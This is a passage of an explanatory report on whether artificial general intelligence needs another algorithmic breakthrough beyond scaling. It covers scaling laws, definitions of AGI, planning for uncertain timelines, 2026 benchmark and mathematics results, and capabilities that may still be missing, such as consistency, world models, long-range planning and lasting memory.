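# Preparing for AGI That May Be One Algorithmic Breakthrough Away

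## What it means to be one breakthrough away from AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the term first, in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). AGI was a distant aim for most of the time since then, but it is now the stated goal of several large companies. They hope to reach it with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to reason, use tools and follow instructions.

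Some researchers expect LLMs to become AGI through scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models while keeping the same basic methods. Others think one or two algorithmic breakthroughs are missing, and still others expect AGI to come from a different kind of system. In this debate, an algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that gives AI an ability, or a large gain in efficiency, that scaling the old methods would not have given in the same time. How many breakthroughs are still needed depends partly on facts about present systems and partly on how one defines "breakthrough" and "AGI", which people in the field define differently.

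### How developers build a large language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. Each time the network produces an output, the algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce it. After enough repetitions, the weights encode patterns in the data, with simple patterns in the early layers and more abstract ones in later layers.

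Nearly all leading LLMs share an architecture (basic design) called the transformer. Its distinctive part is a mechanism called attention. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), the network computes how relevant the other tokens in the passage are and draws information from the relevant ones. In "the cup fell off the table because it was wobbly", attention can connect "it" to "table".

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in text from across the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

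Post-training makes the base model useful, largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, and the training process scores it and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring by checking whether a result is correct or code passes its tests. Developers used this automatic scoring to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle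 and coffee beans against the clues and answered "coffee beans". Writing out the extra steps takes more compute each time someone uses the model.

Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software that provides tools such as a web browser, a code editor and a place to keep notes. In a loop, the model's output names an action, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The model's weights usually stay fixed throughout, so the agent can use something from last week only if the software saved a note and fed it back in as text. Continual learning would instead let the model learn lasting new skills and facts during use, without a new training run and without losing old ones. It comes up often in arguments about what LLMs lack.

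### What a scaling law predicts

The case for scaling rests on a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of very different sizes, the largest about two million times the smallest, and recorded each one's loss. Loss is the error in predicting the next token. It falls as the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. When the model and data were large enough and the compute well spent, the loss followed a power law:

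L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C_c is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so a loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token would rise from about 5% to 7%, then 9%, then 12%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

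These are small returns on large spending. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can train small models cheaply and predict how a very expensive one will perform. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the loss depended almost entirely on model size, data and compute. The network's shape hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

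The formula has a known defect. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that the curve must flatten eventually. A more general version, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents as a local fit to data and not as a theorem, adds a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits without L∞ badly underestimate α, so the 0.050 above is useful for showing the arithmetic but should not be treated as a universal constant.

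A new method can lower the whole curve relating loss to compute. If it reached a loss of 2.67 with the compute that the old method needed for 3.0, it would be worth a tenfold increase in compute, which researchers call a compute-equivalent gain of ten. Other advances add abilities while barely lowering the loss. Nobody has a formula for predicting general intelligence from loss, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, calls the relationship between the two unclear. One can therefore accept the scaling law and still doubt that scaling leads to AGI.

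### Counting the breakthroughs

Most histories of LLMs mention the same few landmarks. The list below follows the one in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, where he forecasts the next advance from how long ago the earlier ones came. The dates are approximate, especially for the 2010 entry, which covers several years of work by many groups.

| Date | Advance | What it added |
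|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Connection strengths that come from examples instead of from a programmer |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Stacked layers, so that later units work on patterns found by earlier ones |
| About 2010 | Modern deep learning | Networks with many layers, large datasets and fast chips to train on them |
| 2017 | Transformer | Attention as the core of the design, and soon afterwards the LLM |
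| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human feedback | Models that follow instructions and hold a conversation |
| 2024 | Reasoning training | Long chains of thought, with more compute at the time of use |

The entries differ greatly in size. The transformer replaced the network design, and developers had to train new models from scratch to benefit from it. Human feedback and reasoning training kept the transformer and each added a training stage after pretraining. Alexander suggests picturing the list as an evolutionary tree and asking how recent the common ancestor of AGI and today's chatbots will be. If they split after 2024, AGI is an LLM with something added. If they split between 2010 and 2017, AGI is a deep learning system with a different design, and much of what developers know about LLMs may not apply to it. People describe both cases as "one breakthrough away".

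Reasoning training shows how hard it is to count breakthroughs, even in hindsight. Alexander puts it in the same list as the transformer. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, counts reasoning models and tool use as major advances since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But when Sarma and colleagues set out the view that current architectures are enough, they include chain-of-thought reasoning among the aids that a scaled-up model would naturally have, along with tool use and document retrieval. In July 2025, reasoning systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A researcher who had predicted in 2023 that LLMs would need another breakthrough to do olympiad mathematics could claim to have been right, and so could one who had expected ordinary improvement to suffice. They could agree on all the facts and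 differ only on whether reasoning training counts as a breakthrough.

The definition given earlier helps somewhat, since it depends on whether more pretraining alone would have produced the same ability in the same time. No developer tested this, and none has much reason to now that a cheaper route exists. The indirect evidence favours counting reasoning training as a breakthrough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, whereas earlier improvements came mostly from larger training runs.

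Some large gains never appear on lists of landmarks. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and comparatively little into more data. Later researchers tested a different split by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher for the same compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* attributes the result to Chinchilla's four times larger dataset. Chinchilla was still a transformer trained to predict text, so this considerable advance came from correcting the balance between model size and data rather than from a new method.

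A forecast that AGI needs "one more breakthrough" is vague until the forecaster names a past advance of about the same size.

### How the definition of AGI changes the distance

Even if people agreed on how large the breakthrough would be, they could still disagree about what counts as AGI. There is no generally accepted test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, and the definitions in use differ considerably.

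OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company thinks its GPT-6 Astra model has probably begun to meet this standard. The charter does not specify which tasks count or how many make "most". Because the definition is based on results, a system with no lasting memory could qualify if it did the work.

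*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a standard theory of human intelligence, and makes each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Newer models are stronger, but a system with full marks everywhere else and none for memory would still score only 90%. By this definition, it would be one ability short of AGI, however much paid work it did.

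Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, also use ten faculties, though not the same ten, and compare the system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Their framework allows more than one bar. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone. A developer could reach the median with present methods and still need something new to reach the 99th percentile.

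What one tests can also change the result greatly. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The AGI Society collected results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard surrounding software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Whether anything is still missing from such a system may depend on whether one accepts notes and stored reasoning as memory or wants the learning to happen in the weights.

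Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which explains part of the 69-year gap. But they also report that rewording a single definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, so some of the gap probably comes from the survey's phrasing.

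### Preparing for an event that may not happen

Governments and companies have to make decisions before these disputes end. The usual method is contingency planning, which means preparing a response to an event that may never occur. Defence planners do this for wars they consider unlikely. They may disagree about the odds of a conflict over Taiwan, an example Sarma and colleagues use, but they work out a response without first agreeing on a number. An event justifies this kind of planning if it is plausible, its consequences would be grave, and a response would need preparation.

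In a plan to prepare for AGI, lead time is how long a measure takes to start working once someone decides on it, and a trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that starts a measure or a review of the plan. Suppose a government wants a team able to test advanced AI systems, that building the team takes two years, and that the earliest reliable warning of AGI comes six months ahead. If the government waits for that warning to start, the team will be ready eighteen months after AGI arrives. The government therefore has to start slow work like this early, and can leave for the trigger only what it can finish in six months. In 2024 wargames that Predd, Chessen and Smith wrote up for RAND, participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had to prepare.

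A planner preparing for AGI first has to ask whether scaling is enough or a breakthrough is still needed. If scaling is enough, spending on chips and data centres gives some indication of when AGI will arrive. Otherwise, AGI could arrive much earlier or much later than a forecast based on that spending.

If something is missing, it is hard to estimate how long it will take to find. Looking for a new training stage for existing models is very different from looking for a replacement for deep learning, and the field's history offers only a handful of cases to judge from.

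Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into products and its measurable effects on the economy or security. These stages could be decades apart or close together. The search for a breakthrough might take fifteen years and its effects only months to spread, in which case a planner who had waited for the discovery would have only those months to prepare.

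## The view that more scale will be enough

Researchers who think present methods will reach AGI expect developers to combine more compute with ordinary improvements, such as more efficient training, a wider range of practice tasks and better software around the model. These researchers claim only that AGI does not need another discovery as large as the transformer.

Supporters of this view argue that AI capabilities have risen with scale over many orders of magnitude, and that nobody has shown where the rise would stop. Abilities that sceptics expected to need new ideas have appeared in systems of the same basic design. Supporters think today's gaps look much like the ones developers have already closed, so more of the same work will probably close them too. Some think it has already closed them.

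### How far scale has carried AI

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produced barely coherent text. GPT-4, released about four years later, answered questions fluently on almost any subject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to one million times as much effective compute as GPT-2. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so a developer who doubles both computing power and training efficiency has four times as much. Counting improvements made after pretraining as well, the factor is closer to ten million.

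Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, divide the yearly growth in effective compute into three parts. Chips deliver about 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year, companies spend about 2.5 times more on them, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go about three times as far:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, developers would repeat the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in five or six years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a model that far beyond it would arrive in 2028 or 2029.

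Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains from algorithms largely to many small changes, and much less to rare breakthroughs like the transformer. This supports the case for scaling, because forecasters can expect small changes to keep coming without knowing what they will be. Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold every year for long. But if it stayed level, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, unless a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed research on algorithms.

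Nobody has shown a limit to scaling, but this supports the view less than it may seem to. Scaling laws are fitted to past data, so they cannot rule out a change outside the range researchers measured. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might last until the end of the decade, which would mean a thousandfold increase in effective compute. They consider it just as possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by then.

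Supporters of scaling can answer that people have predicted many times that it would fall short, and have mostly been wrong. They often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that general methods able to use more compute had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise.

### The evidence from 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, to compare models from different years. A single benchmark would not be enough, because the leading ones often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues point out. The best models then answer nearly every question correctly, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. A combined index can add harder tests as the old ones saturate.

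GPT-4 scored 126 on this index in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The best score rose by 24 points in 29 months and then by another 24 in the next 15 months.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. One of those models, o1-mini, scored 137, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would reach about 167 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was therefore about half a year ahead of the trend. The scores are uncertain by roughly three points either way, so the lead is probably real, but it is too recent to establish a faster trend.

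Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose even more steeply. The test has 2,500 questions from mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Experts wrote each question to have one clear answer that nobody can quickly find online. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 57.2%, and Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% two months later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 2026 models used tools, which the early 2025 models did not have, so the models themselves improved somewhat less than their scores did.

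AI models improved greatly within months on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and that Fable 5 scored 88%. Fable 5 came out in June, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%.

These tests all have known answers, but in the autumn of 2026 AI systems also settled questions that no human had been able to answer. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the first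 version of the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof on November 21, and other researchers have since cut it to about 76,000 lines.

Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ, confirming a 1979 conjecture related to the P versus NP problem. In September, an internal OpenAI model had produced a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. In October, systems from both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. OpenAI's refutation included a Lean-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer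 scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

These results came from continued work on the same family of models, though until recently many people would have said that results like these needed a breakthrough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and does not mention a new kind of system. However, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls Astra "lightly looped", meaning that data passes through some of the layers more than once. If the description is right, OpenAI altered the transformer but did not replace it.

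VentureBeat notes that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The autumn's results are therefore much better evidence that AI can prove difficult statements than that it can decide which statements are worth proving.

### What the trend owes to reasoning training

Epoch's figures are also a problem for the view that scaling in the strict sense is enough. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the overall leaders. GPT-4.5 set the last record among these models in February 2025, with a score of 138. At 6 points a year, they would have reached 174 in about 2031, more than four years after Fable 5.2 did.

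This supports the earlier judgement that reasoning training was an algorithmic breakthrough. Developers might have improved non-reasoning models further if they had kept focusing on them, but probably not enough to close a four-year gap. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports scaling combined with at least one major new method.

Supporters can accept this and keep most of their view. Reasoning training came out of ordinary research at companies already building LLMs. It worked on their existing transformers and improved with more compute. If the field produces a method like this every few years, someone who expects present methods to lead to AGI will be right in practice. They will be wrong only if they said that no breakthrough was needed, which some supporters never claimed.

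### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In September 2026, two prominent executives whose companies benefit from the belief that AGI is here said that it had arrived, or nearly had. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived."

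The AGI Society examined the two statements and found that neither man defined AGI, gave a test for it or set a standard of evidence. It then compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed and found that nobody had tried some of them on the model. For one proposed test, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

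Astra's published scores are also uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests are not strictly comparable, since one test may be harder than another, but they give little reason to think that Astra is equally good at everything. The AGI Society adds that Astra should not get credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, because a stronger internal model found it and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. A company's systems may together do most kinds of cognitive work even if no single system can.

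Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the uses of AI, gave a more guarded verdict on Fable 5.2, calling it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Jagged" means that a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem no harder. A jagged system falls short of AGI as defined here, no matter how well it does at its best tasks.

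So the claim that AGI has arrived is either premature or based on a definition that its proponents have not given. The claim that present methods will lead to AGI is easier to defend, but it has three main objections against it.

### Whether developers will run out of text

Pretraining needs text as well as compute. The scaling law holds only if the dataset is large enough for the model, so a developer who has used all the good text available gains less and less from adding chips. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032.

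That period has begun, and progress has not slowed. The best score on the Epoch index rose from 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026, more than in any comparable period since reasoning models appeared. The leading companies do not publish how much text they use, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has hit the limit, but any that has is still finding enough other ways to improve.

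Developers now rely more on data that models generate. In reinforcement learning on a programming problem, for example, nobody has to write a solution for the model to imitate. The model can attempt a single problem thousands of times, and a developer with more compute can generate more attempts. Genewein and colleagues think that this kind of training, in simulations and in the real world, may help the field overcome a shortage of text relatively smoothly.

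The reply is convincing for programming and mathematics, where a computer can score attempts easily and reliably. It is less convincing for work such as writing a business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether an attempt was good, and people may still disagree. A shortage of human text would matter most for this kind of work, because human examples of it are the hardest to replace.

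### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work

Much of the evidence for rapid progress comes from tasks with checkable answers. Humanity's Last Exam consists entirely of such questions, and Lean can check a proof of any length. If developers both train and test models on checkable tasks, scores could rise quickly while the models improved much more slowly at other cognitive work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three researchers who study AI and society, wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between the two.

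Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried six leading models on its own work and none met the standard it sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index, so ranking first on the index evidently does not mean that a model can do Epoch's work to that standard.

Mowshowitz points to a similar pattern in Anthropic's results. Fable 5.2 beats the company's cheaper Opus 5.5 on many benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. But Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, in which a judge assesses finished work and there is no fully objective answer.

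Theoretical physics has no such checker, so new results can remain in dispute. In the same month as the Riemann proof, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat reports that physicists are still arguing about it. Lean can establish that a theory's mathematics is consistent with its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe nature.

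One answer supporters give is that models improve at tasks for which nobody trained them. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 outperformed most systems built specifically for robots. Alex Albert, an Anthropic employee, remarked that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". These results are good evidence that skills carry over between fields. They are weaker evidence that skills carry over to open-ended work, because robot tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap have a clear success or failure.

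Scores on open-ended tasks are rising too. Mowshowitz highlights a large gain for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index and concludes that the model can handle tasks that AI previously couldn't. Developers can also train models on work that has no single right answer, for example by using human feedback. Human feedback costs more than running a test and can reward an answer that merely looks good, but it doesn't require a proof checker.

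Epoch's test compares a system with an employee of a research organisation, a standard most adults would not meet either. A system could fail the test and still match the median of the sample that Burnell and colleagues would use, people who finished secondary school. Hong's result therefore counts most strongly against definitions of AGI that require expert work.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks, because the models differ in many other ways. A direct test would take two identical copies of a model, give one a lot of extra practice at mathematics and programming, and have experts grade both on open-ended work without knowing which was which. Until someone publishes such a result at the scale of the leading models, it is reasonable to believe that some skill carries over and to remain unsure whether it is enough.

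### Whether a steady trend leads to generality

A rise in the Epoch index shows that models are performing better on the benchmarks Epoch includes, but no score on the index corresponds to AGI. A model could reach 200 or 250 and still lack an ability that the benchmarks do not measure.

This happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The index rose by 24 points in two years, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero for long-term memory storage. Nobody could have seen that lack of progress from the index.

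Smaller differences can also be lost in a single number. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals almost half a year of progress at the usual rate.

The index has risen by about 14 points a year while effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year. If the growth in compute drives the index, each further 14 points requires ten times as much effective compute as the last. The index would then rise more slowly as soon as companies could no longer increase effective compute that fast, regardless of which capabilities were still missing.

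Supporters reply that their argument was always based on more than one graph. The same general-purpose models have improved at law, programming, mathematics, image recognition and the control of robots, mostly without a separate design for each. When one kind of training improves so many abilities at once, the natural explanation is that it improves something they share. Critics who say a particular ability is missing have to explain why it differs from olympiad mathematics or original proofs, which also once seemed beyond LLMs.

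This reply is strong for most abilities but weaker for long-term memory, because a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, and making the model larger does not change that. A supporter can say that notes and saved reasoning substitute for memory well enough, or that AI systems will soon help researchers find a better method. More scale and better software could still lead to AGI if notes are enough, but if AI has to help invent a new way of learning, scaling will have led to AGI through another breakthrough.

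## The view that one or two advances are missing

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI probably still needs one or two big innovations. In an interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he said that developers could still get more out of existing architectures and data, and he rejected the idea that LLMs are a dead end. For him, the only debate is whether large models are "a key component or the only component" of AGI, and he leans towards the former.

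Anyone who holds this view has to say what is missing and why ordinary engineering will not supply it. Hassabis has named consistency, world models, long-range planning, lasting memory and continual learning as candidates at different times. The results of 2026 have weakened the case for some of these much more than for others.

### What Hassabis has said, and when

At a conference in December 2025, Hassabis guessed that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs on "a Transformer level or AlphaGo level", besides scaling, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. His guess is more precise than most because it names past advances, but these two differ a lot. The transformer changed how nearly the whole field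 builds models, whereas AlphaGo combined mostly known techniques to master one game.

His expected date for AGI has moved closer since then. The forecasts below come from Axios, IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026), Y Combinator's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

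| When he spoke | His forecast | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031 to 2034 |
| April 2026 | "2030 or something like this" | About 2030 |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

Between Hassabis's first forecast and his last, the earliest date for AGI moved by two years and the latest by six. He has mostly given up on the slow scenarios. The smaller changes between forecasts are weaker evidence of a change in his view, since Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of Hassabis's earlier figures.

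Hassabis also acknowledged in May that he was using a more urgent tone so that governments, economists and the public would take AGI seriously, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

In April he told Y Combinator that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory were "still unsolved" and that AGI would probably require all of them. Coverage of his October interview with *The Wall Street Journal* doesn't report a new list or say that he withdrew anything from the old one, and 24matins mentions the new date alongside the obstacles from April. He probably now expects the missing advances to come sooner, though he may also now think that scaling will supply some of them.

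His definition of AGI is stricter than the one used here. He told Kantrowitz that it must include both the highest levels of human creativity, such as Einstein's or Picasso's, and physical skill. He has also proposed a test, described by Kanchwala, in which developers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. Almost no human could pass this test. A system could therefore match most people at cognitive work before it met his standard, and with fewer breakthroughs than he expects AGI to require.

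### Consistency

Current models can solve a hard mathematical problem and then get an elementary one wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 136 simple tasks in four versions each, or 544 questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each model every question six times, without tools, and calculated two scores. The single-try score is the chance that one answer is right. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all four versions of a task right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

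The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but their strict scores averaged 85.8%. Some drop was inevitable, because small error rates add up over 16 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been spread at random, its strict score would have been:

0.978^16 ≈ 0.70

The best model actually scored 92.4% on these tasks, because it kept missing the same few questions. On average, it answered 97.5% of questions correctly in all four attempts and 2.1% incorrectly in all four, so its results varied on less than half a percent of them.

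Most of the blind spots involve vision. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks, compared with a fall from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic ones. Failing one version of a task was only weak evidence that a model would fail the other three, whereas a model that couldn't count would presumably fail all four.

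Individual human testers answered 90.8% of these questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try, even though the selection favoured people. The researchers kept only tasks that at least three of four people had solved and at least one model had failed. They did not ask the testers to answer 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

Models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a strict score of 83.4%. Less than three months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92.4%, more than halving the shortfall. Developers seem able to improve consistency without a breakthrough, at least on short questions.

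Long tasks are harder because each step is another chance to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, would complete a thousand steps without error only 37% of the time. Real agents do catch some of their mistakes, but Humanity's First Exam does not measure how well they do so, since every question takes a single turn.

### World models

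A world model is a system's internal model of how its environment works, which it can use to predict what will happen next, especially as a result of its own actions. Hassabis considers world models essential for AGI because a robot, for example, could use one to compare many possible movements before making any. He told Kantrowitz that video generators are a step toward world models. To produce a realistic clip of flowing water, a generator must capture something about how liquids behave. He conceded that the physics in these clips is not fully accurate.

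The results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that LLMs can already build world models of simple environments. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took notes on each game in a compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules they followed and the moves it planned. In a separate trial where Astra could write and run code, it wrote one program to model the patrols of moving guards in a maze and another to check its predictions against what happened.

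Astra also needed less experience than people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. With software that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

These games are much simpler than the real world. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal. A world model for running a company would have to include employees who change their minds and competitors who react. LLMs can evidently form world models, but nobody has shown how far their methods extend beyond closed environments. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, partly for this reason.

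### Planning over months and years

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that people routinely make plans that AI systems cannot, such as spending four years on a degree to have a better job ten years from now. Agents currently handle a long project by dividing it into smaller tasks and keeping the plan in a file, which they read and revise as they work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task would take a human expert if a model can complete it half the time. According to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours in February 2026, up from 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 138 times as long, so reaching year-long projects would take roughly seven more doublings from the February figure. Better models have come out since. But a 50% success rate would be poor for most year-long projects,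 and software is easier to check than most work.

It is difficult to train a model to carry out long plans because it cannot attempt them thousands of times, as it can with a programming problem. A one-year plan produces one result after a year, and it may be impossible to tell which of many decisions caused the success or failure. Simulations can shorten the wait only where someone knows how to simulate the outcome.

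People don't practise long plans thousands of times either. A student usually takes a first degree once, and manages by using habits from shorter projects and learning along the way. Models might also transfer skill from short projects to long ones, as the rising METR figures suggest. Learning along the way is a bigger problem for them, because it depends on what the system can retain.

### Lasting memory

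An LLM's weights stay fixed during use, so new information can go only into its context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at one time. The window holds the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software has added. Each new conversation starts with an empty window, apart from whatever the software puts there.

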